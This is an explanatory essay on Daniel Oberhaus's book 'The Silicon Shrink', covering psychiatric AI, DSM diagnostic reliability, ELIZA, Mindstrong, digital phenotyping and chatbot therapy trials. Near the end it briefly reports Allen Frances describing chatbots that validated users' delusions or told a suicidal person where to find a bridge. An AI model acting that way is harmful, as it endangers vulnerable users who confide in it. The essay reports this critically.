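# Daniel Oberhaus's argument in "The Silicon Shrink" that AI turns the world into an asylum

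## What does "The Silicon Shrink" argue, and how is the book built?

Daniel Oberhaus's *The Silicon Shrink: How Artificial Intelligence Made the World an Asylum*, published by MIT Press in February 2025, is about the use of artificial intelligence to detect, monitor and treat mental disorders. Oberhaus argues that psychiatrists do not understand these disorders well enough for anyone to automate diagnosis. Companies, schools and other institutions are automating it anyway, with software that runs on ordinary phones and computers. He thinks this puts everyone who owns a networked device under a kind of psychiatric observation that was once confined to hospitals.

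Oberhaus puts most of the blame on psychiatry. MIT Press's description of the book says there is "vanishingly little evidence" that these systems help patients, but that the greater risk comes from "deeply flawed psychiatric models of mental disorder", which software can now apply to far more people than any clinician could see. In SecureTalk's *AI Therapy* (2025), a podcast interview from the month the book came out, Oberhaus said "it's psychiatry that has the crisis, not artificial intelligence." He added that he loves AI and is rooting for it to succeed in this field.

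### The author and his question

Oberhaus is a science journalist, not a clinician. He was a staff writer at the technology magazine WIRED, and his first book, *Extraterrestrial Languages* (2019), was about attempts to communicate with aliens. In a review for the journal *Leonardo*, also titled *The Silicon Shrink*, Drayson (2025) writes that Oberhaus's main interests at WIRED were energy and space travel, but that the job gave him a close view of a boom in digital mental health start-ups. He has since founded Haus, a communications agency for "deep tech" start-ups, which build on new science or engineering.

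Oberhaus makes his living helping technology firms describe themselves, and this informs how he interprets what they don't publicize. TWiT's *From ChatGPT to Woebot*, a software-drafted, human-edited summary of another interview, reports him saying that a tech company with data showing its product works will put out seven press releases and hold a web conference. He found it "very curious" that the makers of AI therapy tools had done nothing of the kind.

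Oberhaus had a personal reason for writing the book. His sister Paige died by suicide about ten years before it came out. Drayson recounts that Oberhaus found a note among her belongings with a drawing of a pile of diagnoses, dysfunctions and traumatic events, all suspected causes of her illness. Paige had written "NO ONE KNOWS WHAT THIS IS" beside the drawing.

Her death left Oberhaus wondering whether the data from her devices could have brought help in time, and whether she would have wanted that. His case against the technology likewise has two parts. He argues that the systems have not been shown to work, and that even if they did, constant monitoring for a person's own good would threaten liberty.

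Oberhaus began writing the book in 2018. He told SecureTalk that most publishers turned it down because they thought the subject was too narrow. Then ChatGPT appeared, and people began using it as a therapist.

### What counts as psychiatric AI

Oberhaus's term for the technology is psychiatric artificial intelligence, or PAI. It covers any use of AI to detect, monitor, predict or treat mental disorders. Therapy chatbots such as Woebot, an app that holds text conversations with its users, are the best-known kind, but they are a small part of what he has in mind. He also includes:

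- software that ranks incoming messages to a crisis hotline by how urgent they seem
- Facebook's system for spotting users who may be at risk of suicide
- programs that watch for warning signs on school devices and office computers
- tools that try to read emotions from faces or voices
- attempts to detect depression from smartwatch data

MIT Press's description adds the search for new psychiatric drugs.

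Other writers draw the boundary about as widely. Just Tech's *Big Bad Feelings*, an essay on the politics of AI depression diagnosis, describes research that infers depression from the emotional "fingerprint" of people's Reddit posts, as well as Seabreeze, a collaboration between Apple and the University of California, Los Angeles. Such diagnosis happens "at a distance, invisibly in the background, without human intervention". The essay notes that people in the academic studies have usually given informed consent and that the research teams publish their methods. Its concern is what happens once corporate partners find their own uses for the results.

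The broad definition of PAI matters a good deal to Oberhaus's argument, because the asylum comparison would be hard to understand if the term covered only chatbots. Someone who confides in a chatbot has at least chosen to open the app, but a pupil whose school laptop scans for signs of distress may not have chosen the scanning or even know about it.

### The early chapters: two fields that grew up together

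The book is roughly chronological. It opens with a preface and an introduction, followed by "Ones and Zeroes Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest" (a play on Ken Kesey's novel about a psychiatric ward) and "The Paranoid Computer". These early chapters cover history and are meant to show that the problems with PAI are older than the smartphone.

As Drayson summarises it, the psychiatric side of the story starts after the Second World War, when mental health care moved from the asylum towards the private consulting room. Mental health became something anyone might work on, ill or not. Psychiatrists also took up new drugs and tools without a theory of why they worked. The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's list of disorders and their qualifying symptoms, then gave them a checklist format that suited insurers and, later, programmers. By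 Oberhaus's account, everyone was therefore a potential client of psychiatry, and its diagnoses were in a form computers could process, well before the computers were ready.

An early landmark on the AI side is the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. It was a simple model of a nerve cell that could learn to sort patterns into two classes. Each input, such as the brightness of one point in an image, is a number *x*, which the machine multiplies by a weight *w*. It then adds up the products, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ..., and gives one answer if the total passes a threshold and the other if it does not. After each mistake, a rule adjusts the weights towards the correct answer. Somebody has to supply the correct answers, which is easy for letters or shapes, but Oberhaus thinks nobody can do it reliably for mental disorders.

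Oberhaus concludes that psychiatry and AI were close in this period. Drug-based psychiatry got started around the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, and he told SecureTalk that people building intelligent machines looked to psychiatry departments for ideas. (Rosenblatt was a psychologist, not a psychiatrist, so "psychiatry" is a little loose here.) People were already talking about using such machines on patients by the 1960s, though Oberhaus thinks this has only started to happen in about the past ten years.

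### ELIZA and PARRY

The first program that people treated as a therapist was ELIZA, which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released in 1966. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one, changed words such as "my" to "your", and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. In Scientific American's example, a user types "I feel bad about myself" and ELIZA replies, "Do you often feel bad about yourself?" If a sentence held no keyword, the program could return to something the user had typed earlier. In an exchange that Lapham's Quarterly's *Talking Cure* reprints from Weizenbaum, the client enters only the word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has to do with the boyfriend who made the client come. The reply looks insightful, but the program needed only a template and a phrase stored from earlier to produce it.

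Weizenbaum was studying how people and computers communicate and had no plan to build a therapist. He made his program, ELIZA, imitate a Rogerian therapist, who mostly repeats the patient's own words, because that role requires almost no knowledge of the world. Oberhaus calls the choice a "convenient kind of hack". *Inside ELIZA's Source Code and Its Multiple Personalities*, a notice of a recent book by researchers who studied the original code, reports that ELIZA could take on several personas, including the therapist, DOCTOR.

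People still confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He was fascinated that people could forget they were talking to a machine. According to Drayson, he was more worried that people who knew perfectly well it was a machine still wanted to tell it private things. He thought that accepting such a program as good enough would reduce our idea of a therapist to a processor of information. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* reports that he called the idea of a computer serving as a judge, a therapist or a teacher "a monstrous obscenity."

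The psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby had worked at a large state mental hospital where, as 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* reports, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. Compared with that, a program like ELIZA seemed useful because it would be cheap and people might speak more freely to it. The astronomer Carl Sagan went further and imagined a network of psychotherapy terminals in cities.

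Colby's own program, PARRY, reversed the roles, so the computer played a patient with paranoia and the human did the interviewing. He based it on the psychologist Silvan Tomkins's theory that paranoia is a defence against shame. He hoped psychiatrists could test theories or train on a simulated patient instead of real people. The reasoning was that researchers who understood a disorder should be able to reproduce it in a program.

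According to Drayson, the project led Colby to conclude that psychiatry had few explanatory models worth simulating, and he grew more critical of its diagnostic categories at a time when studies were casting doubt on whether psychiatrists could agree on a diagnosis. He kept pursuing the wider idea, however, and later developed an interactive program called "Overcoming Depression".

Oberhaus uses both men's objections. Weizenbaum's is a moral objection that would apply even to a program that worked perfectly. Colby argues on scientific grounds that a programmer cannot model an illness that nobody can explain. Oberhaus's main argument is much closer to Colby's, which is the more hopeful of the two because better science could in principle answer it. He returns to Weizenbaum's concern when he discusses dignity and surveillance.

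Both chatbots were on show at the International Conference on Computer Communication in 1972, where engineers gave the first public demonstration of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Vint Cerf, who later co-designed the internet's basic protocols, also connected the two programs to each other for fun. Oberhaus prints the full transcript and cheerfully calls it nonsense. He argues from the demonstration that psychiatry and AI have been together since "the birth of the internet". That seems right, but the event's significance is easy to overstate, because the network was not built around the chatbots. Oberhaus remembers "a handful" of programs on display, whereas Drayson describes 36 terminals with access to 29 machines, and the offerings included chess and air traffic control.

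### From the phone to the reform proposals

Chapter 4, "Swipe Psychiatry", turns to the present. Swipe psychiatry is Oberhaus's name for diagnosing and steering people through the way they use their devices. (MIT Press's description calls it "swipe psychology".) The chapter builds on digital phenotyping, which means inferring someone's mental state from data such as typing and scrolling speed. It extends the argument from measuring people to influencing them, since a platform that detects a low mood can also change what the user sees next. Oberhaus borrows from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued that organisms shape themselves by altering their surroundings. If digital platforms are now part of the human environment, whoever controls the platforms has some power to change the people on them. Drayson reports that Oberhaus and the writers he cites think the technology is vapourware at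 best and leads to "soft totalitarianism" at worst.

Chapter 5 is titled "The Silicon Shrink Will See You Now." The later part of the book surveys apps, emotion recognition and the mental health projects of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Drayson finds the companies oddly half-hearted in this account. They start projects and then stop them, partly because the measurements prove unreliable and partly because they fear controversy or harming users. Oberhaus also describes leaks from psychological support services and how they affected clients.

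Chapter 7, "Where PAI Goes From Here", is the last before the afterword and proposes remedies. Oberhaus wants explainable algorithms, open data, public registries of AI systems, accountability laws, stronger privacy and proper clinical trials. He argues that a psychiatrist must be able to explain a diagnosis to the patient, who can dispute it or go to someone else, so software that does a psychiatrist's work should meet the same standard. His proposals imply that he doesn't want to ban the technology, and Kirkus Reviews likewise notes that he doesn't entirely dismiss the chance that machines could be put to good use in future.

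### The argument in five steps

Since Oberhaus argues largely through history and examples, the following numbered version is a reconstruction:

1. Psychiatry's diagnostic categories are unsound. They group symptoms together, and nobody has shown that most of them pick out real, distinct conditions.
2. AI applies these categories at scale. A clinician's mistake affects one patient, while the same mistake in software can affect millions of people.
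3. Nobody knows which signals reveal a disorder, so the systems collect everything they can.
4. Institutions and platforms install the systems without proof that they help, and often without giving people a real way to opt out.
5. People therefore end up watched rather than cared for.

The first two steps are the core of the book. TWiT summarizes Oberhaus's argument as "we don't understand mental disorders well enough to automate them at scale."

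Step 3 does not follow logically from step 1 alone. A developer who doesn't know which signals matter could run a small trial, or wait. Ignorance leads to mass collection only when data is cheap and there is a commercial or institutional motive to collect it, and Oberhaus thinks both conditions hold. He told SecureTalk that the prevailing attitude is "let's just Hoover up everything" and look for correlations.

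Oberhaus acknowledges a serious reply to step 3. Some researchers want all this data because the existing categories are poor, and they hope to find better ones in it. "Hell of a goal," he said. "I love that goal." But he objects that the approach is not working as advertised. The two sides can agree on step 1, but he takes the weakness of the categories as a reason to hold back, while the researchers take it as a reason to gather more data.

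Steps 4 and 5 depend less on the science than they seem to. Even if someone discovered how to detect depression accurately from a laptop, a school could install the detector without telling anyone and have no counsellor to send the pupils to.

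## Why does Oberhaus think psychiatry is not ready for AI?

Oberhaus compares psychiatric AI to a program that recognises cats. If the program calls a cat a dog, anyone can see the mistake, because people agree on what a cat is and could check the animal's DNA if they had to. Psychiatrists have no such agreement or test, he told SecureTalk, so "we can't actually define the cat". If a model labels someone depressed and ten psychiatrists check the diagnosis, "they'll give you 11 different answers".

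Oberhaus is aware of biased data and opaque models, but he regards them as problems that AI developers have in every field. The lack of an agreed right answer is peculiar to psychiatry, so he thinks the crisis is in psychiatry and not in AI.

He also says that psychiatry is the only field of medicine where outcomes have got markedly worse in recent decades, citing rates of suicide, youth depression and drug deaths. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include people who never saw a psychiatrist and depend on much besides treatment. Oberhaus himself suspects that psychiatrists find more disorder because they define it more broadly, which would make rising rates of depression poor evidence that treatment is failing.

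His case is better where he looks at how psychiatrists arrive at a diagnosis.

### The checklist

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *You Aren't In The DSM* (2025), describes how much psychiatrists used to disagree on diagnoses. In a 1949 study, three clinicians agreed on a patient's specific diagnosis only 20% of the time. In 1971, researchers showed American and British psychiatrists the same videotaped interviews. For some patients, most of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia, while most of the British diagnosed something else, such as manic-depressive illness.

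The manual's third edition, DSM-III (1980), was meant to fix this. The previous edition described "anxiety neurosis" in a sentence or two about "anxious over-concern extending to panic". Under the current rules for generalized anxiety disorder, a clinician must find excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months, at least three of six listed symptoms, and significant distress or impairment. Most of these criteria would be easy to turn into a computer program.

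### Reliability and validity

A diagnosis is reliable if different clinicians give it to the same patient, and valid if it picks out a real, distinct condition. A classification can be reliable without being valid, as in astrology. Any two astrologers will agree that someone born on 1 April is an Aries, so the classification is almost perfectly reliable, but you can't learn anything about the person's character from it.

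In the book, Oberhaus compares psychiatric AI to "grafting physics onto astrology". A physicist can calculate the position of Mars very precisely, but that doesn't make a horoscope any better. Similarly, a phone can record someone's typing speed to the millisecond, but that precision doesn't help if the diagnostic category the data is used to assign is unsound.

He goes further and says that the DSM failed even at reliability, which he calls its entire purpose. "It didn't work," he told SecureTalk, "and it hasn't worked for the past 50 years". That is too sweeping. Researchers usually measure reliability with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

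kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each diagnose depression in half of their patients, they would agree half the time by chance. If they actually agree on 65% of patients, kappa is (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.3. If they agree on 83%, it is 0.66.

The DSM-III's field trial found an overall kappa of 0.66 for its main group of disorders. Robert Spitzer, who led the DSM-III, and his colleagues cited the figure in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*. They objected to a proposal by the team testing the fifth edition to treat 0.4 to 0.6 as a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 as acceptable.

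The report on the DSM-5 field trials described the reliability scores of six diagnoses as "questionable" but acceptable, according to Psychiatric News (2012). Two of the six, major depression and generalized anxiety disorder, are among the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, blamed this partly on the test itself, because two clinicians saw each patient on separate occasions, and depression and anxiety can change over a few weeks. Other diagnoses did better. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* lists post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), childhood ADHD, borderline personality disorder and alcohol use disorder as reliable, and estimates that two-thirds of patients in a general practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit.

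So Oberhaus is wrong about the manual as a whole but has a good case on depression, a common target of detection software. If two clinicians agree on only 65% of patients, a model that perfectly imitated one of them would be marked wrong on about a third of patients when scored against the other, and nobody could tell from the score which clinician had made the mistakes.

### Validity and the missing biomarkers

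Much of the profession agrees with Oberhaus about validity. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main government funder of research in the field, said the DSM's weakness was its lack of validity. In *Transforming Diagnosis*, Insel (2013) compared the manual to a system that sorts patients by "the nature of chest pain or the quality of fever". Doctors in other fields gave up that approach because symptoms alone rarely show which treatment is best.

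Later research has not validated the diagnostic categories. Aftab explains that family history, genes and the course of an illness don't all point to the same boundaries for schizophrenia, as psychiatrists had once hoped they would. Data on relatives suggest a broad spectrum, data on prognosis suggest a narrower illness, and many of the associated genes are also linked to bipolar disorder and autism. Psychiatry at the Margins' *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms* reports that when statisticians group symptoms by how often they occur together, many classic DSM disorders either break into smaller clusters or merge into larger ones.

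A biomarker, a measurable biological sign that shows a disease is present, such as a blood value, would settle many of these arguments. Oberhaus told SecureTalk that psychiatry has no biomarker for any disease it claims to treat. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 822 transcript* (2025), he limits the claim to "undisputed" biomarkers, which is easier to defend. *Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Recognizing Mental Disorders*, a review of the field, likewise finds no clinically useful biomarker that can confirm major depression.

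The comparison with other fields is somewhat circular, though, because once a mental disorder is found to have a clear physical cause, other specialists tend to take it over, and psychiatrists keep the ones nobody has explained. For example, asylums were once full of people with "general paralysis of the insane", until doctors traced it to syphilis.

The categories still have some use. Aftab calls the DSM "a practical, serviceable tool" and notes that, across large groups, its diagnoses correlate with how patients fare and which treatments they respond to. He also says that biological processes such as inflammation are clearly involved in mental illness, though they don't match the DSM's categories neatly. Star signs have no comparable evidence behind them, so Oberhaus's analogy with astrology is unfair to psychiatry on this point.

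### What 227 and 636,120 mean

Kirkus Reviews cites the book's figures of 227 ways to qualify for a diagnosis of depression and more than 600,000 for PTSD.

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, which allows 256 combinations (126 with five symptoms, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine). But at least one of the symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest. That rules out the 29 combinations that include neither (21 with five symptoms, 7 with six and 1 with seven), leaving 227.

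The DSM-5 divides the symptoms of PTSD into four groups, and a patient needs a minimum from each:

- at least one of five symptoms of re-experiencing the trauma: 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways
- at least one of two avoidance symptoms: 2² − 1 = 3 ways
- at least two of seven changes in mood and thinking: 2⁷ − 1 − 7 = 120 ways
- at least two of six symptoms of arousal, such as being easily startled: 2⁶ − 1 − 6 = 57 ways

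Multiplying these gives 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120. Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013), in *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, compared this with 79,794 under the previous edition.

The counts show that one label can cover people with quite different symptoms. That matters to anyone training a model on the label, since the model has to find something all these people share. But the counts don't show that a diagnosis is invalid. The total for PTSD grew eightfold because a committee added three symptoms and regrouped the list, presumably not because traumatised people had become that much more varied. The total for depression also rises from 227 to as many as 10,377 if you count, say, sleeping too little and sleeping too much as separate symptoms, as Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021) explain in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*.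 And PTSD, with 636,120 combinations, did better than depression in the DSM-5 reliability tests.

The raw total also treats every combination as equally likely. Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations* that a few typical combinations are common and a great many are very rare. This helps psychiatry, because most clinicians will recognise the typical cases. But Spiller and colleagues warn that findings from clinical samples may not carry over to the large group of people with rare combinations, and an AI model trained on such samples could well fail those people too.

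### Checking the history

Oberhaus supports his case with three episodes from the DSM's past, and he gets details wrong in each.

Oberhaus told TWiT that in 2013 NIMH stopped funding any study that relied purely on DSM criteria, because they were so inaccurate. But Insel announced that the institute would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories" and would support projects that cut across or subdivided them. He said reliability was the manual's strength, the opposite of what Oberhaus takes NIMH to have conceded. Within weeks, Insel and Lieberman, the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association, wrote in a joint statement, *DSM-5 and RDoC*, that NIMH "has not changed its position on DSM-5" and that the manual remained the standard for diagnosing patients, though it was "no longer sufficient for researchers". NIMH's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria, starts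 from brain function and behaviour instead of diagnoses. Aftab reports that it is still very far from being usable by clinicians.

Oberhaus gives PTSD as his example of a disease "created by committee". He says Vietnam veterans lobbied for the diagnosis because they could not get insured treatment for suffering that had no name. Politics did influence the DSM-III, the edition of the manual that introduced the diagnosis. But doctors had been describing something similar for decades. Psychiatric Times' *When PTSD Walks Down the Hall* traces the modern idea to "shell shock" in 1915. The veterans' campaign explains when the condition got its official name but doesn't settle whether it is real.

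The best of Oberhaus's three examples is homosexuality, which was removed from the DSM-II in 1973 after organised protests. He wrongly dates the removal to the DSM-III, which came out seven years later, but this doesn't weaken his argument. A program trained in 1970 to detect homosexuality from people's behaviour might have matched psychiatrists' diagnoses very well, yet every correct answer would have done harm. Researchers could not have discovered this problem by testing the program against those diagnoses, because such a test can't show that a diagnosis should not exist.

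### Prediction without diagnosis

There is a good objection to all this. A model doesn't have to diagnose anyone.

A hospital might want to predict which patients will attempt suicide in the next three months. Staff can record whether a patient made an attempt, so a developer can train a model on old records and test it on new patients without anyone deciding who had major depression. The same approach could help to choose treatments. Researchers would randomly assign patients to one of two drugs, record who recovers, and train a model to predict which kinds of patient do better on which drug. Both models learn from what happened to patients, so it doesn't matter that psychiatrists disagree about diagnoses.

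Insel's argument supports the same conclusion. He complained that researchers had been rejecting biomarkers because they didn't match DSM categories, which he likened to rejecting electrocardiograms because many patients with chest pain have normal ones. If the categories are the problem, tools that bypass them seem like part of the solution. Oberhaus himself gives an example of software that didn't need to diagnose anybody. He told SecureTalk that Crisis Text Line, a counselling service, was "very, very effective" at reaching people quickly because its software ranked incoming messages by urgency.

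Judging from his other remarks, Oberhaus would probably reply that few outcomes are as clear as a suicide attempt. "Relapse" usually means that a patient's symptoms have returned, and "response" to a drug usually means a lower score on a symptom questionnaire, so these measures still depend on psychiatry's concepts. He asks "what the hell is mania?" when he discusses software that might link a twitch of the thumb to the onset of mania.

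He would also say that a forecast helps a patient only if somebody can do something useful with it. He keeps asking whether these systems improve outcomes, and a model could predict suicide attempts quite well without preventing any.

The first reply is only partly convincing. A questionnaire score is a crude measure, but a patient who sleeps again and goes back to work has improved, whatever the illness was. The second reply is stronger, but it has nothing to do with the DSM. Unsound categories are a good reason to distrust software that diagnoses people, but not to reject every psychiatric use of AI. For the other uses, Oberhaus has to rely on his argument about evidence.

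### Do patients get better?

Oberhaus told TWiT about a company whose website advertised large benefits from its chatbot for college students with depression. He looked up the study behind the claim and found that the chatbot had done better than a government pamphlet in a two-week test with about 50 students. He conceded that this result was "not nothing."

Oberhaus was speaking from memory and named no paper, but his description closely fits a 2017 trial of Woebot. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), Woebot was the first mental health chatbot tested in a randomised trial. Researchers assigned 70 young adults to two weeks with either Woebot or an NIMH e-book about depression. Depression symptoms fell more in the Woebot group, while anxiety fell in both groups with no clear difference. Oberhaus's summary is a bit unkind but basically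 fair.

A stronger result appeared in March 2025, a month after his book. Researchers at Dartmouth College had spent more than five years building Therabot, a chatbot that composes its own replies, whereas Woebot had relied mostly on scripted ones. They recruited about 200 people who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder, gave half of them the chatbot for four weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list. The Therabot group improved significantly more, and symptoms fell by about half on average among its members with depression.

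The trial included no human therapists, so it can't show that bots do as well as human clinicians or better, although MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* introduced it as evidence of that. Nick Jacobson, one of the researchers, based the comparison on results from other studies of therapy, with other patients. The trial itself compared the bot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the difference may come from the attention and hope that any treatment brings.

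The Dartmouth team said Therabot needed more trials before wide release. In *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*, Hughes (2026) found that the team was still working on that question in August 2026.

### Is a chatbot better than nothing?

Defenders of AI therapy usually reply that most people have no therapist to compare it with. Oberhaus makes their case well himself, telling TWiT that about two-thirds of US counties have no practising psychiatrist, that stigma keeps people away, and that even friends in New York who can afford therapy struggle to get it. The gap is far larger worldwide. In an interview with Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, Frances, who chaired the task force for the DSM's fourth edition, cites World Health Organization estimates of a billion people in need and a million clinicians. If each clinician saw 40 patients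 at a time, 96% of those people would still have no clinician.

The health researcher Charlotte Blease makes a similar argument about medicine in general in *Dr. Bot: Why Doctors Can Fail Us—and How AI Could Save Lives* (2025). She says critics should compare AI with the doctors people actually get, who are overworked and make mistakes, if they can get one at all. Oberhaus accepts some of this. He reminded his TWiT hosts that doctors vary in quality too, and that some patient is being treated by the worst one.

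He also doesn't tell people to stop using chatbots. His barber uses ChatGPT for therapy almost daily. A woman at a book festival told him that her husband had refused therapy for years, tried ChatGPT, and was now willing to see a human therapist. Oberhaus thinks cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, suits software quite well, and he would be delighted if it worked.

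When people tell Oberhaus that a chatbot is better than nothing, he asks "can you prove that?" and says they can't. By June 2025, when he said this, they partly could, because Therabot had passed a trial against a waiting list, which tests whether a chatbot is better than nothing. He has a stronger case when he asks for proof that a chatbot is at least as good as a human therapist. That is the right test for an insurer or health service that wants to replace its therapists with software, but not for someone who has no chance of seeing a therapist.

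The better reply to the access argument is that people mostly use products that researchers have not tested. Oberhaus's barber uses ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and Therabot's results are little evidence of how well it works as a therapist. A chatbot can also be worse than nothing. Frances describes chatbots that validated users' delusions, or told a suicidal person where to find the nearest bridge. He thinks people with severe mental illness should not use chatbots as therapists until they are much safer, though he expects chatbots to become normal as assistants to human clinicians.

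The shortage of clinicians also justifies only those tools that provide some care themselves. Software that flags a distressed pupil or employee adds to the number of people who need to see a clinician, and there are already too few clinicians.

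## How does psychiatric monitoring spread beyond the clinic?

A psychiatrist may see a patient for an hour a week. To learn about the other 167 hours, the psychiatrist relies on the patient's memory or on short questionnaires the patient fills in between visits. Oberhaus told TWiT that this gap is why AI appeals to so many clinicians. Most patients carry a phone, which could fill in much of what the clinician misses.

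In Oberhaus's account, monitoring spreads beyond the clinic because of uncertainty. Researchers don't know which signals go with depression or mania, so they collect as many as they can. They also don't know when a crisis will come, so they have to keep collecting. And a school or employer that wants to find people in trouble who have never seen a psychiatrist has to monitor everybody.

Digital phenotyping uses the data a device produces as a by-product of use, such as typing speed, location and call records, to infer a person's mental state. Oberhaus calls this data digital exhaust. The method doesn't require the content of messages, and Oberhaus told SecureTalk that "it doesn't actually matter what I'm typing".

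Oberhaus's own term, swipe psychiatry, is harder to define. Drayson uses it for predicting and influencing mental health through mobile devices, while MIT Press makes the larger claim, in its description of the book, that it is quickly becoming the dominant way to diagnose and treat mental disorders. There is little sign of that in clinics. Galatzer-Levy, Aranovich and Insel wrote in *Can Mental Health Care Become More Human by Becoming More Digital?* (2023) that, apart from the use of Zoom, clinical work had changed little since the twentieth century.

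Oberhaus is right that researchers collect a lot of data. *Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress*, a 2025 review, describes work on mild depression that used GPS, the microphone, the light sensor, call logs, Bluetooth, keyboard activity, text messages, app use and several other sources. But researchers may have another reason to collect so much, besides not knowing which signals matter. *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression*, a March 2026 review, found that the best predictions came from studies that combined several kinds of data. If that holds up, developers will want to collect a lot even after they learn which signals matter.

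### The supporters' case

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues argue for digital phenotyping, and they are aware of the problems with psychiatric diagnosis. Insel had criticised the DSM while head of NIMH, and Galatzer-Levy co-wrote the paper that counted 636,120 ways to have PTSD. They point out that a person with diabetes can wear a continuous glucose monitor, while psychiatry has nothing similar. They also cite a study in which fewer than 20% of clinicians used validated rating scales to check whether treatment was working.

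They hope that phones and watches could warn of a relapse before it happens, like a car's "check engine" light. Their example is Anna, a history teacher with depression and a heroin addiction. She noticed that her depression and her urge to use opiates often got worse after she had slept poorly and had less contact with other people. Her watch now helps her spot the change in her sleep, and she calls her psychiatrist sooner.

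Anna chose to wear the watch, sees the data, and decides what to do about it. Her situation is very different from a school scanning a pupil's laptop, and Oberhaus's objections to compulsory monitoring don't apply to it. But he also asks whether the technology works, and that question still applies.

### What happened to Mindstrong

Oberhaus's main example of digital phenotyping is Mindstrong, a start-up that tried to turn typing and scrolling into a "digital biomarker". When asked which disorders the app might detect, co-founder Paul Dagum said "all of them." Insel joined in 2017, after leaving NIMH and working briefly at Verily, Google's sister company for health research. Oberhaus calls Insel a co-founder, but Scientific American's *Can a Mood-Predicting Smartphone App Work?* names Dagum and Rick Klausner as the founders.

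*Patient, Know Thyself*, a promotional page on the website of Tom Gruber, who worked with Dagum, explains that using a phone takes some mental effort, so changes in how a person taps and scrolls might reveal changes in memory and self-control. The app gathered these data about 3,000 times a day. In the page's success story, the app detected a problem in a woman with bipolar disorder and psychosis who had seemed well. She had given her care team permission to receive alerts. They talked to her, and she checked herself into hospital.

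One story can't show how often the app was wrong. Insel told the health news site STAT, in an article republished by Scientific American, that data supporting one of the company's claims would appear soon. But KFF Health News' *This App Says It Can Detect Mental Health Problems* noted that most of the company's main claims lacked published, peer-reviewed data.

Mindstrong closed in 2023. Oberhaus says it had raised $100 million, but that was the size of one funding round. The company raised $160 million in total, according to Axios' *'Natural consolidator' SonderMind buys Mindstrong assets* (2023). Oberhaus also says the company never explained why it closed, and he suspects the product didn't work.

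Ten former employees, including founders, gave a fuller explanation to Ravindranath (2023), a reporter at STAT. Many described intense pressure, some of it from investors, to sell a product they thought wasn't ready. Dagum said he spent too much time on the road and not enough in the lab. Mindstrong gradually became an ordinary online counselling service, and MobiHealthNews' *Mindstrong sells tech assets to SonderMind, shuts down operations* adds that funding for digital health was shrinking by the end. The closure is therefore weak evidence that phone data can't reveal a relapse, and better evidence that investors will fund such a product long before anyone has shown that it works.

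Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also worried that they "were building a smoke alarm when Anna needed a fire extinguisher." Even an accurate warning would have done little for her without treatment. All three left the start-up where they met in 2019. They don't name it, but Mindstrong was Insel's company at the time.

### How much phone data can predict

*Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review from July 2026, reports that some studies detected anxiety from phone data with more than 90% accuracy. But the median study had only about 60 participants, and few followed people for longer than 12 weeks. A model trained on dozens of signals from 60 people can easily find patterns that are there by chance. Only 2% of the studies had tested their model on new people from somewhere else, which is the usual check for this problem.

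*Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, also from July 2026, reports a harder test, in which the researchers measured how much phone data added once they already knew how severe a person's symptoms were at the start. It added only a modest amount in a sample of mostly non-patients. The researchers suggest that phone data may be least informative for people with mild symptoms, which would make it less useful for monitoring the general public.

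According to *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, a March 2026 review, researchers studying depression usually rely on questionnaires and rating scales to determine who is depressed. A model trained on those results can at best predict how people would have answered. That could still be useful when a patient stops answering, but it doesn't solve psychiatry's problem of defining depression.

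Developers seem to know that the tools need supervision. For *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools*, Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 developers, many of whom wanted a clinician to interpret the output in light of the patient's history. Outside the clinic, there may be no clinician to do this.

### The psychiatric surveillance economy

Oberhaus takes part of his explanation for this spread from Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism". Zuboff describes a business model in which companies gather data on what people do, use it to predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions. She argues that this also gives companies a reason to steer behaviour, because doing so makes their predictions more reliable. Oberhaus calls the psychiatric version a new front in the same development. Companies and institutions collect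 data in the name of mental health, and the data can then be used for other purposes.

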